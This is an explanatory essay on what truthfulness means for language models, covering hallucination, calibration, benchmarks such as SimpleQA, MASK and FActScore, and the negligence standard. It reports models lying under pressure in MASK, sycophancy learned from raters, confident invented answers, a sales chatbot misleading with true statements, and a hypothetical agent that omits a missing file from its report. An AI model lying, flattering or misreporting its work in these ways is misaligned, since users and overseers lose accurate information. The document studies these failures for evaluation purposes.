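# Defining truthfulness for language models: accuracy, calibration and contested claims

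## What is being asked of a truthful language model

A language model is a computer program that produces text, and chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini run on one. A truthful model does not state falsehoods, judged against the facts rather than anything the model may believe. The companies that build language models say they want truthfulness, as do the researchers who test them and, more recently, the governments that buy or regulate them. But the word covers several demands. A tester may want correct answers to exam-style questions, someone asking about a drug dose may care more that the model indicates when its answer is uncertain, and a legislator may have political fairness in mind. A model can meet one demand and fail another, so calling it truthful means little without specifying which demand it met.

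### How a model comes by its answers

At each step, a language model uses the text so far to estimate how likely each possible next token (a word or part of a word) is. The program picks one of the likely tokens, adds it to the text and repeats the process. The pick is usually partly random, so the same question can get different answers.

Developers build a language model in two stages, which *A practical risk framework for large language model use* (Sharpton, Davis and Alexiev, 2026) describes for working scientists. In the first, pre-training, they train the model to predict the next token across an enormous body of text, adjusting it when its predictions miss. The model picks up grammar and a great deal of knowledge this way, along with the errors and outdated claims in the text. Nobody labels the sentences true or false. As OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) points out,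 the model gets only examples of fluent language and has to approximate the overall distribution of language from them.

Post-training then turns a predictor of text into an assistant that answers questions. In one common method, reinforcement learning from human feedback, people rate the model's answers, and developers adjust the model to make the kinds of answer rated highly more likely. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, improvements in AI systems come increasingly from techniques that developers apply after the initial training.

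The model also learns the raters' preferences. Research reviewed in *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* (2026) suggests that people tend to prefer responses that agree with them, and *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) adds that they often prefer confident, fluent answers to hedged ones. Raters can therefore score a plausible invention higher than "I don't know". Sharpton and colleagues trace sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with its users and avoid contradicting them, to this stage of training.

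Many chatbots can now search the web or open documents, which helps when the fact is recorded there, but a model can still misread the page it retrieves.

### Hallucination

Next-token prediction does not check statements against the world, so a language model can hallucinate, which means confidently stating a plausible falsehood. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked the model DeepSeek-V3 three times for the birthday of Adam Tauman Kalai, the paper's first author, and told it to reply only if it knew. It gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, but Kalai's birthday is in the autumn.

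The definition of hallucination excludes many errors, such as misspelt words and wrong guesses that the model presents as guesses.

Some writers use "hallucination" differently, for any output that nothing in the training data or the prompt supports. By that definition, a model that guesses a birthday correctly is hallucinating, but one that repeats a popular myth from its training text is not. Researchers also separate *intrinsic* hallucinations, which contradict the user's prompt, from *extrinsic* ones, which contradict the training data or the outside world. Kalai and colleagues give an intrinsic example in which they asked DeepSeek-V3 how many Ds are in DEEPSEEK. The correct answer is 1, but the model answered 2 or 3 in ten separate trials. The false birthdays are extrinsic. They are also a good example of what *Soft-Community Kernel Rényi Spectrum for Semantic Uncertainty Estimation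 in Large Language Models* calls confabulation, where a model lacks the knowledge to answer, answers anyway, and gives incompatible answers on different tries.

A model that has processed enough text rarely misspells words, because spelling follows patterns. Birthdays follow no pattern, so a model cannot work out a date that its training text never mentioned. In *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) use this to derive a lower bound on hallucination. In a simplified setting, a model that has only been pre-trained should hallucinate on at least roughly the share of facts that appear exactly once in its training data. If 20% of birthday facts appear once, one should expect hallucinations on at least 20% of birthday facts. Country capitals appear many times, and models rarely get them wrong. The bound holds even if every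 sentence in the training text is true, so repeating other people's mistakes cannot be the only cause of hallucination. It does not cover models after post-training, when they can learn to decline to answer.

AAP's *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks*, a press release for the safety report, lists hallucinations among the failures that have become less common. Hallucinations still occur, however. For their 2026 paper, Kalai and colleagues asked three popular chatbots what "PGGB" stands for. ChatGPT offered "Polynomial Gaussian Gradient Bandwidth", Claude a closed-end investment fund, and DeepSeek "Perfect Guard Group Buy". All three answers were wrong, and none of the chatbots responded that it did not know.

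### Benchmarks

Evaluators use benchmarks to compare models. A benchmark is a fixed set of questions, usually with a reference answer for each. A grader, which may be a person or, for speed, another language model, marks each response against the reference answer. The evaluator then adds up the marks and reports a score, most often the share of questions the model got right.

SimpleQA, a benchmark that often comes up in arguments about truthfulness, has 4,326 factual questions, such as which years Antonio López de Santa Anna was vice president. OpenAI reports that its model GPT-5-thinking-mini got 22% of the questions right and 26% wrong, and gave no specific answer to the other 52%. The share of right answers looks poor, but the model looks rather careful if one counts wrong answers instead. It got a little under half of the questions it attempted right.

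Consistent practices for evaluating AI are "only beginning to emerge", according to *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, in which the US standards institute NIST asks for comments on draft guidance. NAAIMES (2026), an international network of evaluators, has also published a best-practice document, but it does not cover how to interpret results. Evaluators therefore have no agreed account of what a score of 22% shows about a model's truthfulness.

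### Four questions

A benchmark of this kind works only where somebody can write the reference answer. How easily they can do so varies a great deal, and what an instruction to "be truthful" amounts to varies with it:

- What is a certain private person's birthday? There is a correct date, but the model may have no way of knowing it, and then being truthful means not making one up.
- Do vaccines cause autism? The evidence says no, and being truthful means saying so, including to a user who hopes to hear otherwise.
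- Does a rise in the minimum wage cost jobs? Economists disagree, so being truthful means describing the disagreement correctly and not claiming more certainty than the evidence allows.
- Who were the three most influential Americans of the twentieth century? No fact settles this, and being truthful constrains the facts a model gives in support of its choice more than the choice itself.

The vaccine and minimum-wage questions are both politically disputed, but the research on them differs. Large studies have looked for a link between vaccines and autism and have not found one. Results from minimum-wage studies vary, partly because a small rise in a rich city and a large one in a poor region may have different effects. The minimum-wage question is also ambiguous, because "cost jobs" could mean dismissals, slower hiring or shorter hours. Whether a rise is worthwhile is a further question about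 values, which a perfect count of jobs would not answer.

It is hard to say what further evidence could settle who the most influential Americans are. The US law firm ZwillGen asked three chatbots this question and published their answers in *Truth Isn't a Factory Setting* (2026). All three put Franklin Roosevelt first and had Martin Luther King in their top three. ChatGPT's remaining choice was Albert Einstein, while Claude and Gemini both chose Henry Ford. The firm was arguing that regulators have no external standard for the "best" output. It printed only one list per chatbot, so some of the difference may be chance. None of the three lists is false, but a list that included Gandhi would be false, so the truth does exclude some answers. Einstein is a borderline case, as ZwillGen notes, because he was a naturalised American and the question does not specify whether that counts.

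### Five notions that go by the name of truthfulness

People who ask for truthful models often have one of the following in mind:

- Accuracy is the share of questions a model answers correctly, as judged against a reference answer.
- Honesty is asserting only what the speaker believes.
- Calibration is the match between stated confidence and actual hit rate: of the claims to which a model gives 70%, about 70% are true.
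- Abstention is declining to answer because the model does not know, as distinct from refusing on grounds of policy.
- Even-handedness is treating opposing political positions with equal engagement and quality.

Being well calibrated, being clear and not using true statements to mislead are each different from not stating falsehoods. In *Truthful AI*, an early and detailed attempt to set standards in this area, Evans, Cotton-Barratt and colleagues (2021) count all three as part of what they call broad truthfulness. They want AI systems to have all these qualities, but they consider the broad notion too vague for precise standards, so they settle on the narrower target of avoiding false statements.

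DeepSeek-V3's reply of 1 January to the birthday question shows how the notions differ. The reply is false, so it fails on truthfulness and scores zero for accuracy. It is harder to say whether it is dishonest, because that depends on whether the model has any belief about the date (the other two dates suggest that it has no settled one). "I don't know" would have been an abstention, not a falsehood, and would also have scored zero for accuracy. "1 January, but this is a blind guess with about one chance in 365" would have been well calibrated but almost useless.

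Even-handedness is irrelevant to questions about birthdays. It may well help with questions about the minimum wage, since a model that presented only one camp's studies would give a poor picture of the research. It can hurt with questions about vaccines, because a model that gave the claim of a link the same standing as the evidence against it would leave its user worse informed.

### What hangs on the choice

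The choice of notion matters partly because scores influence which models are built and deployed. Kalai and colleagues observe in their 2026 paper that developers optimise scores throughout a model's development, including when they select data, architectures and algorithms, and also use scores to help decide which models to deploy. If evaluators measure accuracy and call it truthfulness, developers will select for accuracy, even though accuracy scores reward a guess over an admission of ignorance.

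The word now also appears in law and government contracts. US federal purchasing rules call for truthfulness in the language models that agencies buy. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces US consumer-protection law, wants to treat some undisclosed departures from accuracy as deception. It released this proposal for comment in July 2026 as the *Policy Statement Concerning the Suppression of Accuracy in Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026). In its announcement, the FTC (2026) explains that President Trump had directed it to address state laws that require changes to the "truthful outputs of AI models". The digital-rights group EFF, which wants the proposal withdrawn, sees it as a continuation of an earlier executive order, "Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government".

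The phrase "truthful outputs" is easy to apply to a birthday but much harder to apply to a list of influential Americans. Someone has to decide where it applies and who judges. In 2021, Evans and colleagues warned that political interests could capture the bodies that judge whether AI statements are true and use them for propaganda or censorship. They also thought the core of the first standards might persist for decades.

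## Truthfulness, honesty and negligent falsehood

Evans and colleagues separate truthfulness from honesty with two conditions on what an AI system asserts. With *p* standing for any claim, they are:

- Truthful: if the system asserts *p*, then *p* is true.
- Honest: if the system asserts *p*, then the system believes *p*.

Neither condition implies the other. Suppose a shop's chatbot tells a customer "The heater is in stock", and treat the stock list in its instructions as what the chatbot believes. There are four possibilities:

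| | A heater is on the shelf, so the statement is true | The shelf is empty, so the statement is false |
|---|---|---|
| **The list shows a heater, so the chatbot believes the statement** | The list is right and the chatbot repeats it. | Someone bought the last heater a minute ago and the list has not caught up. This is an honest falsehood. |
| **The list shows none, so the chatbot does not believe the statement** | The chatbot ignores the list because its training rewarded sales, but a delivery has just arrived. This is a dishonest truth. | The chatbot ignores the list for the same reason, and the list is right. This is an ordinary lie. |

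A blind guess is harder to classify. If DeepSeek-V3 had no belief about Kalai's birthday, then stating a date as fact broke the honesty condition, but it was not a lie, because a liar has to believe the claim is false.

Both conditions apply only to what a system asserts, so a system that never asserts anything satisfies them. Because no useful system can avoid every error, Evans and colleagues also use "truthful" for systems that rarely state falsehoods.

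### The argument for a negligence standard

Evans and colleagues wanted a rule that outsiders could enforce. People already have rules against lying, and the simplest course would be to extend those to machines. The case for a different rule goes roughly like this:

1. Lying requires intent. Legal penalties and social censure for lying therefore often depend on what the speaker meant to do.
2. It is unclear what a language model intends, or even what it believes, so intent is hard to establish.
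3. A model's falsehoods can do harm without any intent. If developers train a model to make sales, and false statements sell, training will favour false statements, and one system can then give personalised versions to millions of people.
4. A rule for AI should therefore look at the statement, and ask whether it was false and whether the system should have recognised that.

This rule forbids *negligent falsehoods*, which are false statements that an AI system of its time should have been able to recognise as too likely to be false. DeepSeek-V3's birthdays are clear examples, since a blind guess among 365 days is nearly always wrong. A model that repeats a finding from every current textbook is not negligent if scientists overturn the finding next year. The standard depends on what AI systems of the time can do, so it rises as they improve.

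One alternative, a rule against *harmful* falsehoods, would require someone to trace the consequences of each statement, and it would miss people who never find out that a system deceived them. Another alternative is to require only honesty. But if inspectors check only that a model's statements match its beliefs, a company that profits from a false claim does best with a model that believes it. For example, a supplement seller's chatbot could pass inspection while recommending a useless pill, as long as it believed the pill worked.

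The premise about intent is right about lying but overstated as a description of the law. A careless false statement can be enough for liability in negligent misrepresentation and in some US defamation cases. This makes the proposal less novel but also supports it, because courts have long experience of judging what a careful speaker would have checked.

The claim that nobody can establish a model's intent has weakened since 2021. Researchers can now infer something like a belief from a model's answers, as the next tests show. But they use questions prepared in advance and scenarios that give the model a motive to deceive. These methods would not show a court what a chatbot intended in one disputed conversation, so I think the claim still holds for enforcement, though much less for research.

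The premise that harm can occur without intent does not depend on a theory of machine minds. Raters' preference for a confident made-up answer over "I don't know" is a mild example of such harm.

This conclusion is harder to apply than it looks because someone has to decide which statements are false. Evaluators can measure only whether their judges accept a statement, so developers will train models to produce statements that judges accept, even when the judges are wrong. A sixteenth-century panel, for example, would have failed a model that did not recommend leeches for a fever.

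Another difficulty is that whether a careless statement is false depends partly on luck. If Kalai's birthday had been 15 June, DeepSeek-V3's answer would have been just as careless, but true. An evaluator could penalise every statement that was too likely to be false, even if it turned out to be true, but that rule would assess confidence more than truth.

Evans and colleagues would base penalties on how clearly false a statement is, not on the damage it does, because damage is hard to trace. But blatant errors often fool fewer people. A reader is more likely to believe that the United States has 370 million inhabitants than that it has three billion. Suppose a blatant error and a subtle one do the same expected harm, each initially has a small probability *p*, and halving the probability of one doubles that of the other. If the blatant error carries four times the penalty, a developer who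 minimises penalties will choose probabilities *a* (blatant) and *b* (subtle) that minimise 4*a* + *b* while *ab* = *p*², which gives *a* = *p*/2 and *b* = 2*p*. Total harm is then proportional to 2.5*p*, compared with 2*p* when the probabilities are equal, so the penalties have increased harm by 25%. The trade-off is artificial, but it shows how a developer could reduce its penalties while increasing harm.

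### Misleading without a falsehood

A chatbot selling a used car could answer a question about accidents with "The last inspection found no damage". This may be true even if the car was in an accident after the inspection. The buyer would wrongly conclude that the car had never been in an accident, but the chatbot would have made no false statement to penalise.

Critics think a truthfulness standard that bans only falsehoods could be harmful as well as incomplete. If training still rewards a model for misleading people, the model may respond to the ban by relying more on selective facts, suggestive stories and convenient silences. A certificate of truthfulness would encourage people to trust the model. They would then trust it most where it misleads them, whereas a few obvious lies might have taught them caution. This argument is based on incentives, and the effect has not been measured.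 It is also much weaker for models that err only by accident, since they gain nothing by misleading people in other ways.

Evans and colleagues propose a partial solution called truthfulness amplification. The user asks a follow-up question, such as whether a neutral third party would consider the earlier answer misleading. The chatbot selling the car must then either admit that its answer was misleading or state a falsehood, which the standard does cover.

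This works well for a professional tester, who can ask such questions thousands of times before release, but ordinary buyers will ask only if they already suspect something. A system that knows its users well might also mislead only those who never ask. Whether a description is misleading also depends on what the user cares about. A short description of a car may give an accurate idea of its engine but a poor idea of how rusty it is.

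Hedging does not solve the problem either. If a medical model has good evidence that a drug is safe in pregnancy but replies "I have no idea", many users will take that as a warning and be misled. The reply is arguably a false statement about the model itself, but proving that requires a way to find out what the model believes.

### Measuring honesty apart from accuracy

A factual quiz shows whether a model can give the right answer, but not whether it will still do so under pressure to say something else. *The MASK Benchmark* (Ren, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) tests these separately by comparing the model's statement under pressure (*S*), its belief (*B*) and the truth (*T*). The benchmark counts a lie when *S* differs from *B*, and an inaccuracy when *B* differs from *T*. Evans and colleagues use "truthfulness" to mean that *S* matches *T*, so a model is also truthful if its beliefs are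 accurate and its statements match them.

The benchmark has 1,500 examples, of which 1,000 are public. Each one starts from a proposition with a checkable answer, for instance that the US poverty rate in 2020 was above 5% (it was 11.4%). The test then runs as follows:

1. A *pressure prompt* puts the model in a realistic situation where a false answer would serve some purpose, such as a press statement or a grant proposal. The prompt gives a reason to lie without ordering the model to do so.
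2. Separately, the evaluators put the question neutrally, three times. For yes-or-no propositions they add two indirect questions to see whether the belief holds up.
3. Another language model reads each response and extracts the answer it commits to, if any.
4. A program compares the answers. If the neutral answers are missing or inconsistent, the model has "no belief" on that point, and Ren and colleagues do not count a lie.

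They exclude prompts that offer new evidence, since these might change the belief itself. They also exclude questions on which the truth is subjective or widely debated. One group of examples omits the neutral questions because the prompt already supplies the facts, as the shop's stock list does.

The evaluators tested more than 30 models. In the selection below, "neither" covers evasions, refusals and cases where the model had no belief. Accuracy is the share of examples on which the model's belief was correct.

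| Model | Lied | Explicitly honest | Neither | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 2 | 63.0% | 14.2% | 22.8% | 72.5% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 53.5% | 20.8% | 25.7% | 71.6% |
| GPT-4o | 44.5% | 21.8% | 33.7% | 78.6% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 26.6% | 47.6% | 25.8% | 82.2% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 13.1% | 13.9% | 73.0% | 23.0% |

GPT-4o and Grok 2 differ by only six points in accuracy but by more than eighteen in lying, so accuracy alone does not determine how often a model lies. Ren and colleagues define the honesty score as 100% minus the share of lies, which gives Llama 3.2 1B, in the bottom row, a score of 86.9%, far above Claude 3.7 Sonnet's 73.4%. Yet the smaller model was explicitly honest on only about one example in seven. It mostly evaded the question or had no stable belief to contradict.

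The same effect complicates the finding about scale. Across 27 models, those trained with more computing power had more accurate beliefs (a rank correlation of 0.87) and lower honesty scores (−0.60). When Ren and colleagues left out the examples on which a model had no belief, the negative correlation between computing power and honesty weakened. It disappeared on a stricter version of the test, which counts a model as lying if it lies in any of ten attempts. The results support the claim that scale alone does not make models honest, but they are weaker evidence that scale makes models dishonest.

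Two checks suggest that the automated marking is decent but imperfect. On 150 examples, its final results agreed with manual labels 86.4% of the time. The evaluators also asked GPT-4o, outside its assigned role, whether its earlier answer had been true. Its replies matched the benchmark's classification in 83.6% of the cases that were clearly honest or clearly lies.

Some prompts ask the model to continue a draft containing falsehoods or to produce disinformation for other readers, and it is then unclear who is lying. A human ghostwriter who complied would share the blame, but the draft might not count as the ghostwriter's own assertion. Ren and colleagues build the intent to mislead into the scenarios and do not test for it separately, so a high score for lying may partly reflect a willingness to write what the user wants.

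Later models do much better. According to the digest *Honesty & Hallucinations*, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview includes a MASK honesty rate of 95.4%. The digest also lists 90.3% for Claude Opus 4.6 and 89.1% for Claude Sonnet 4.6. If Anthropic calculates the rate as Ren and colleagues do, Mythos Preview lied on fewer than one example in twenty. Some of the gain could come from models having seen the public examples during training. Ren and colleagues held back 500 examples to detect this, and Scale Labs bases its leaderboard on a private set.

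### Whether a model believes anything

All these figures depend on the assumption that a model has beliefs it can contradict. In *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models* (2023), the philosophers Benjamin Levinstein and Daniel Herrmann examined attempts to read a model's beliefs from its internal activity. These methods use probes, small programs that learn to tell true statements from false ones by the activity they produce. The probes did badly on simple variations such as negated sentences. Levinstein and Herrmann also pointed out that a probe can detect something that merely accompanies truth, such as how commonly people say a sentence.

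MASK relies on answers instead of probes, but a version of the worry remains. The neutral question is also a prompt, and a stable reply to it might show only what the model says when playing a helpful assistant. Ren and colleagues reply that they need only a working definition, in which a belief is an answer the model gives without pressure and keeps to across related questions. They also cite experiments in which a model that had learned a fact, such as the location of the Eiffel Tower, used it consistently across different prompts. This definition is enough to identify contradictions worth knowing about, even if one would not call the model's stable answers beliefs.

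Michael Hicks, James Humphries and Joe Slater argue in *ChatGPT is Bullshit* (2024) that ChatGPT's errors are bullshit, rather than lies or hallucinations, because it aims to produce text that looks right. They take the term from the philosopher Harry Frankfurt, for whom a liar keeps track of the truth in order to hide it, while a bullshitter does not care what the truth is.

Levinstein and Herrmann reply that a system trained only to predict text may still come to track the truth, because doing so helps prediction. Animals similarly evolved to perceive their surroundings, although natural selection favours only reproduction. The MASK results are consistent with both views. A model that answers correctly when asked neutrally and wrongly under pressure has the truth available in some sense, but one would also expect a bullshitter to say whatever the situation calls for. The negligence standard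 applies under either view, because indifference to the truth does not excuse carelessness.

### What an honesty score counts

*From Values to Benchmarks* (Samson, Gornishka and colleagues, 2026), a Dutch evaluation of more than 30 models for government use, gave GPT-5 a score of 0.76 for factuality and only 0.14 for honesty. The honesty score is the share of 530 Dutch prompts on which a model acknowledged a limitation, as judged by three other language models. It was defined this way because experts at the City of Amsterdam had said that a model may fail to answer as long as it is open about its limits. The evaluation did not elicit GPT-5's beliefs, so the low honesty score cannot show that GPT-5 contradicted them.

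The prompts fall into five groups, and the scores vary a lot between them:

| What the model should acknowledge | GPT-5 | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| Its information may be out of date | 0.10 | 0.61 |
| The question rests on a false premise | 0.32 | 0.70 |
| The question calls for specialist expertise | 0.01 | 0.04 |
| The question leaves out necessary information | 0.28 | 0.30 |
| The request involves something other than text | 0.01 | 0.51 |

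The model Apertus 70B was asked who the first female prime minister of the Netherlands was, although no woman had held the post. It named Dries van Agt, a man, before correcting itself, and the evaluators marked the response as dishonest. By the definitions of Evans and colleagues, the response contains a falsehood, but whether it was dishonest depends on what the model believed when it wrote the name.

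GPT-5's results are still a reason for caution for a city that wants its chatbot to admit ignorance. Samson and colleagues suspect that recent training rewards confident answers. They call GPT-5 the least honest model they tested, though their detailed results show four models with lower scores. They ran the models with step-by-step reasoning switched off or at its lowest setting, so GPT-5 might do better in ordinary use. The expertise questions are little help in choosing a model, because no model scored above 0.12 on them.

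An honesty score means little unless the reader knows what the evaluators measured. GPT-4o had the highest honesty score in the Dutch evaluation, at 0.43, yet it lied on 44.5% of the MASK examples. These results are compatible because a model can readily admit that its information is old and still write a false press statement on request. Even within Anthropic's system card, Claude Mythos Preview has an honesty rate of 95.4% on MASK and 80.0% on a test of whether it rejects false premises. Ren and colleagues note that Anthropic's 2023 honesty evaluations checked whether models gave accurate and factual information, which is a test of accuracy.

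### Omission

MASK deliberately excludes omissions. It compares a model's statement with its belief, and an omission provides no statement to compare. Omissions matter more as models carry out long tasks and report back.

An agent asked to total a company's sales from twelve monthly files might find only eleven, add those up, and report the sum as the total of the files in the folder. Every sentence in the report is true, and the agent may believe them all, so the report can satisfy both definitions. The manager still gets the wrong figure for the year, because people who assign a task assume there were no problems if none are reported.

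This expectation makes the silence a failure of honesty in the everyday sense. No report can mention everything, and readers don't need to know the order in which the agent opened the files. A test for omission therefore has to specify in advance what the reader does need to know. An evaluator can remove a file, give the agent the task and check whether the final report mentions that the file was missing.

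A manager who suspects a gap can ask the agent whether anything was missing. If the agent omitted something and answers "no", it has now also made a false statement, which is negligent if the agent could have checked the folder.

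## Accuracy: how an answer is marked true or false

A model's accuracy score can change by many points depending on how an evaluator writes the questions, sets the reference answers and marks the responses. SimpleQA is a good example to follow because OpenAI published its rules and checked its own work for mistakes.

### Writing the questions and the answer key

Wei, Nguyen and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring short-form factuality in large language models*, required every SimpleQA question to have a single, indisputable answer. "Where did Barack and Michelle Obama meet?" breaks this rule because "Chicago" and "the law firm Sidley & Austin" are both right, so the writer has to ask which city or which company. Answers must also stay the same over time, so a question about a character's partner in a television series has to specify the season.

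OpenAI built the set in four steps:

1. A human annotator writes a question and an answer, with a link to a web page that supports the answer.
2. The annotator reads responses from four OpenAI models and drops the question unless at least one of them is wrong.
3. ChatGPT screens the question for breaches of the rules, such as a missing unit of measurement, and OpenAI returns faulty questions to the annotators.
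4. A second annotator answers the question without seeing the first answer. OpenAI keeps the question only if the two answers match and the annotators' sources come from at least two websites.

The second step deliberately makes the benchmark hard, so a 40% score on SimpleQA does not mean that a model gets 60% of people's ordinary questions wrong.

Two annotators can also agree on a wrong answer. To estimate how often the answer key was faulty, OpenAI had a third annotator answer 1,000 of the questions, and 56 of the answers did not match the key. In 15 of these cases the automatic grader had made a mistake, and in 13 the third annotator had answered incompletely or misread a source. The other 28 mismatches were due to real faults in the questions or the key, so Wei and colleagues put the error rate at about 3%. Some questions did not specify whether a distance was by road or by air. Reputable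 websites gave different dates for Richard Nixon's retirement from the Naval Reserve. John Lennon's psychedelic Rolls-Royce appeared at the same exhibition in both 2014 and 2015, so a question about the year had two right answers.

This check cannot detect a mistake that all three annotators made. Such mistakes are a real possibility because Wikipedia is a source for about 3,500 of the 4,326 questions, so the true error rate may be somewhat higher.

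### Marking free text

Models answer in sentences, so a grader has to decide whether "He scored in the 83rd minute, I believe it was Weghorst" matches the reference answer "Wout Weghorst". OpenAI uses ChatGPT as the grader. It is given the question, the reference answer and the response, and marks the response correct, incorrect or not attempted. A response that names both Weghorst and a player who did not score is incorrect, even if it hedges the second name. Wei and colleagues read 300 marked responses and disagreed with the grader on two.

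However, most responses are easy to mark, so a low overall rate of disagreement can hide frequent disagreement about the difficult ones. In *SimpleQA Verified*, Haas, Yona and colleagues (2025) looked for difficult responses by having the grader mark each response ten times and reading the ones whose marks varied most. Approximate numbers often caused the variation. For example, the reference answer to one question is that the astronomer Annie Jump Cannon could classify 200 stars an hour, and a model answered three a minute, or 180 an hour. The grader's marks also varied when a response added correct details or suggested that the information did not exist.

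### Correcting SimpleQA

Haas and colleagues at Google cut SimpleQA to 1,000 questions. The original was repetitive, with 119 questions about the founding of Colombian municipalities alone.

| Reason for removing questions | Questions left |
|---|---|
| (original set) | 4,326 |
| Same source page as another question | 3,095 |
| Too similar to another question | 2,664 |
| Source website restricts use by AI developers | 1,855 |
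| Too many on one topic or with one type of answer | 1,218 |
| Ambiguous, or sources disagree | 1,073 |
| Three leading models all answered correctly | 1,000 |

Only 145 of the 3,326 removals were for doubtful answers, but they made up 12% of the questions left at that stage, four times OpenAI's estimate of the error rate. The figures are not strictly comparable, since a question can have conflicting sources and still have the right answer in the key. Part of the gap probably comes from the preference for hard questions. When the key is wrong, a model that answers correctly is marked wrong, so a filter that keeps the questions models get wrong will also tend to keep those with faulty keys.

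Haas and colleagues also changed how the grader treats numbers. The old instructions required a match to the last significant figure. The new key gives a range, so the number of UN Volunteers who served in 2019 can be anything from 8,199 to 8,365, where the old answer was 8,282. This change raised the F-score of Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro from 56.5% to 58.4%, although the model was the same. (The F-score combines the share of all questions a model gets right with the share it gets right among those it attempts.)

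The ranges are sensible for a test of knowledge, but they mean an answer can be marked accurate without being true. One question asks for the exact number of visitors to Edinburgh Castle in 2018, and the key accepts anything within about 5% of 2,111,578. A model that said the exact number was 2,050,000 would get full marks for a false statement. *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) has a separate "partially correct" grade for answers that are right but not precise enough.

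### Recent scores

In September 2025, Gemini 2.5 Pro answered 55.3% of the SimpleQA Verified questions correctly and GPT-5 answered 50.9%. Claude Opus 4 answered 19.2% correctly, but it declined to answer almost two-thirds of the questions and got 54.1% of the rest right. Models that could search the web answered nearly all the questions correctly, so the benchmark is useful mainly for testing what a model has memorised, though researchers also use SimpleQA to study when models guess.

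Google's FACTS suite covers more ground. Cheng, Jacovi and colleagues (2025), in *The FACTS Leaderboard*, combine a memory test with tests of web search, of answering from a supplied document and of answering questions about images. The memory test has 2,104 questions, all of which five openly available models had failed. In December 2025 some of the leading models scored as follows:

| Model | Memory | Web search | Supplied document | Images | Average |
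|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 76.4% | 83.8% | 69.0% | 46.1% | 68.8% |
| GPT-5 | 55.8% | 77.7% | 69.6% | 44.1% | 61.8% |
| Claude 4.5 Opus | 30.6% | 73.2% | 62.1% | 39.2% | 51.3% |

These scores are a year old, and developers have released stronger models since, but the differences between columns are still informative. Claude 4.5 Opus was far behind on memory but fairly close on web search, so the memory column matters little to somebody choosing a chatbot that can look things up.

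Gemini 2.5 Pro helped select the memory questions and marked the responses, which might favour Google's models. Cheng and colleagues compared its marks with those of a panel that included models from OpenAI and xAI, and the ranking stayed the same. Three people also verified each question and answer. Neither check rules out an advantage from how the questions were selected, since the set includes only those for which Gemini, with search, had found an answer that Wikipedia supported.

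### Long answers, claim by claim

Wei and colleagues leave open whether a model that does well on short questions also writes accurate long answers. *The Curious Case of Factual (Mis)Alignment between LLMs' Short- and Long-Form Answers* (2025) describes how to test this by asking a model five questions separately and then all five in one query. But most long answers have no reference answer to compare them with, and a biography may mix dozens of true and false claims.

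Min, Krishna and colleagues (2023), in *FActScore*, split each answer into short statements with one piece of information each, and check every statement against a chosen source. The score for an answer *y* is

*f*(*y*) = (number of claims in *y* that the source supports) ÷ (number of claims in *y*).

A model's FActScore is the average of *f*(*y*) over the prompts it answers. Min and colleagues asked three systems for biographies of 183 people and had human annotators check the claims against English Wikipedia. InstructGPT scored 42.5%, ChatGPT 58.3%, and PerplexityAI, which searches the web, 71.5%. ChatGPT's score fell from 80% to 16% as the people became more obscure.

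The formula counts claims that are *supported*, not claims that are true. One of PerplexityAI's biographies said that the actor Kang Ji-hwan had donated money to charities. His Wikipedia page mentioned no donations, so the claim counted against the system, though he may well have made some. Min and colleagues examined 30 of PerplexityAI's unsupported claims. Seven were errors of this kind, which an annotator can find only by reading the whole page and noticing that something is missing. Three others were annotation mistakes, and in one case Wikipedia was inconsistent.

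Claims irrelevant to the request also lower the score. Based on the published percentages, excluding them would raise PerplexityAI's score from 71.5% to about 85% and ChatGPT's from 58.3% to about 65%.

Human checking cost about $4 per biography, so evaluators now mostly use language models for it. In SAFE, a method Google DeepMind researchers introduced in 2024, a language model splits the answer into claims, searches Google for evidence on each one and decides whether the results support it. *FactAlign* (2024) used Wikipedia instead of Google Search to save money. Its counts of supported claims had a correlation of 0.93 with SAFE's, but the correlation for unsupported claims was only 0.82.

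### A worked example

Suppose a model writes: "Marie Curie, a physicist and chemist, was born in Warsaw in 1867. She won Nobel Prizes in physics and chemistry, helped to discover polonium, and died in 1944. She kept a cat in her laboratory and disliked lecturing in winter."

One natural way to split this gives ten claims: physicist, chemist, born in Warsaw, born in 1867, Nobel Prize in physics, Nobel Prize in chemistry, polonium, death in 1944, the cat, and the lectures. Suppose the source supports the first seven, contradicts the death date because Curie died in 1934, and does not mention the cat or the lectures.

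A coarser splitter might keep "physicist and chemist", "born in Warsaw in 1867" and the two Nobel Prizes as one claim each, which leaves seven claims. A finer one might add "Curie was born", "Curie won a Nobel Prize" and "Curie has died", which makes thirteen. The score then depends on the splitter and on how the evaluator treats the two claims that the source does not mention:

| Number of claims | Unmentioned claims count as false | Unmentioned claims are left out | Unmentioned claims count as true |
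|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 4 of 7 (57%) | 4 of 5 (80%) | 6 of 7 (86%) |
| 10 | 7 of 10 (70%) | 7 of 8 (88%) | 9 of 10 (90%) |
| 13 | 10 of 13 (77%) | 10 of 11 (91%) | 12 of 13 (92%) |

The same three sentences can score anywhere from 57% to 92%, depending on the marking rule. FActScore uses the rule in the first column. This helps catch invented details about obscure people, which often appear in no source. But it also penalises a model for true claims that aren't in Wikipedia.

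Splitting also affects scores on real data. In *A Closer Look at Claim Decomposition*, Wanner, Ebner and colleagues (2024) applied several splitting methods to the same biographies and got different FActScores. Their own method found an average of 42.3 claims per biography that were actually in the text, while another found 20.0. They prefer fine splitting because it shows where an error is. If a text describes Charles Babbage as "a French mathematician, philosopher, and food critic", a splitter that leaves out "food critic" also hides a mistake. However, some methods produced claims that were not in the text, such as "Rights are civil" from a mention of civil rights. Very small claims can also lose the context that a checker needs, and *The Warrant Gap* (2026) concludes that neither very fine nor very coarse splitting is ideal.

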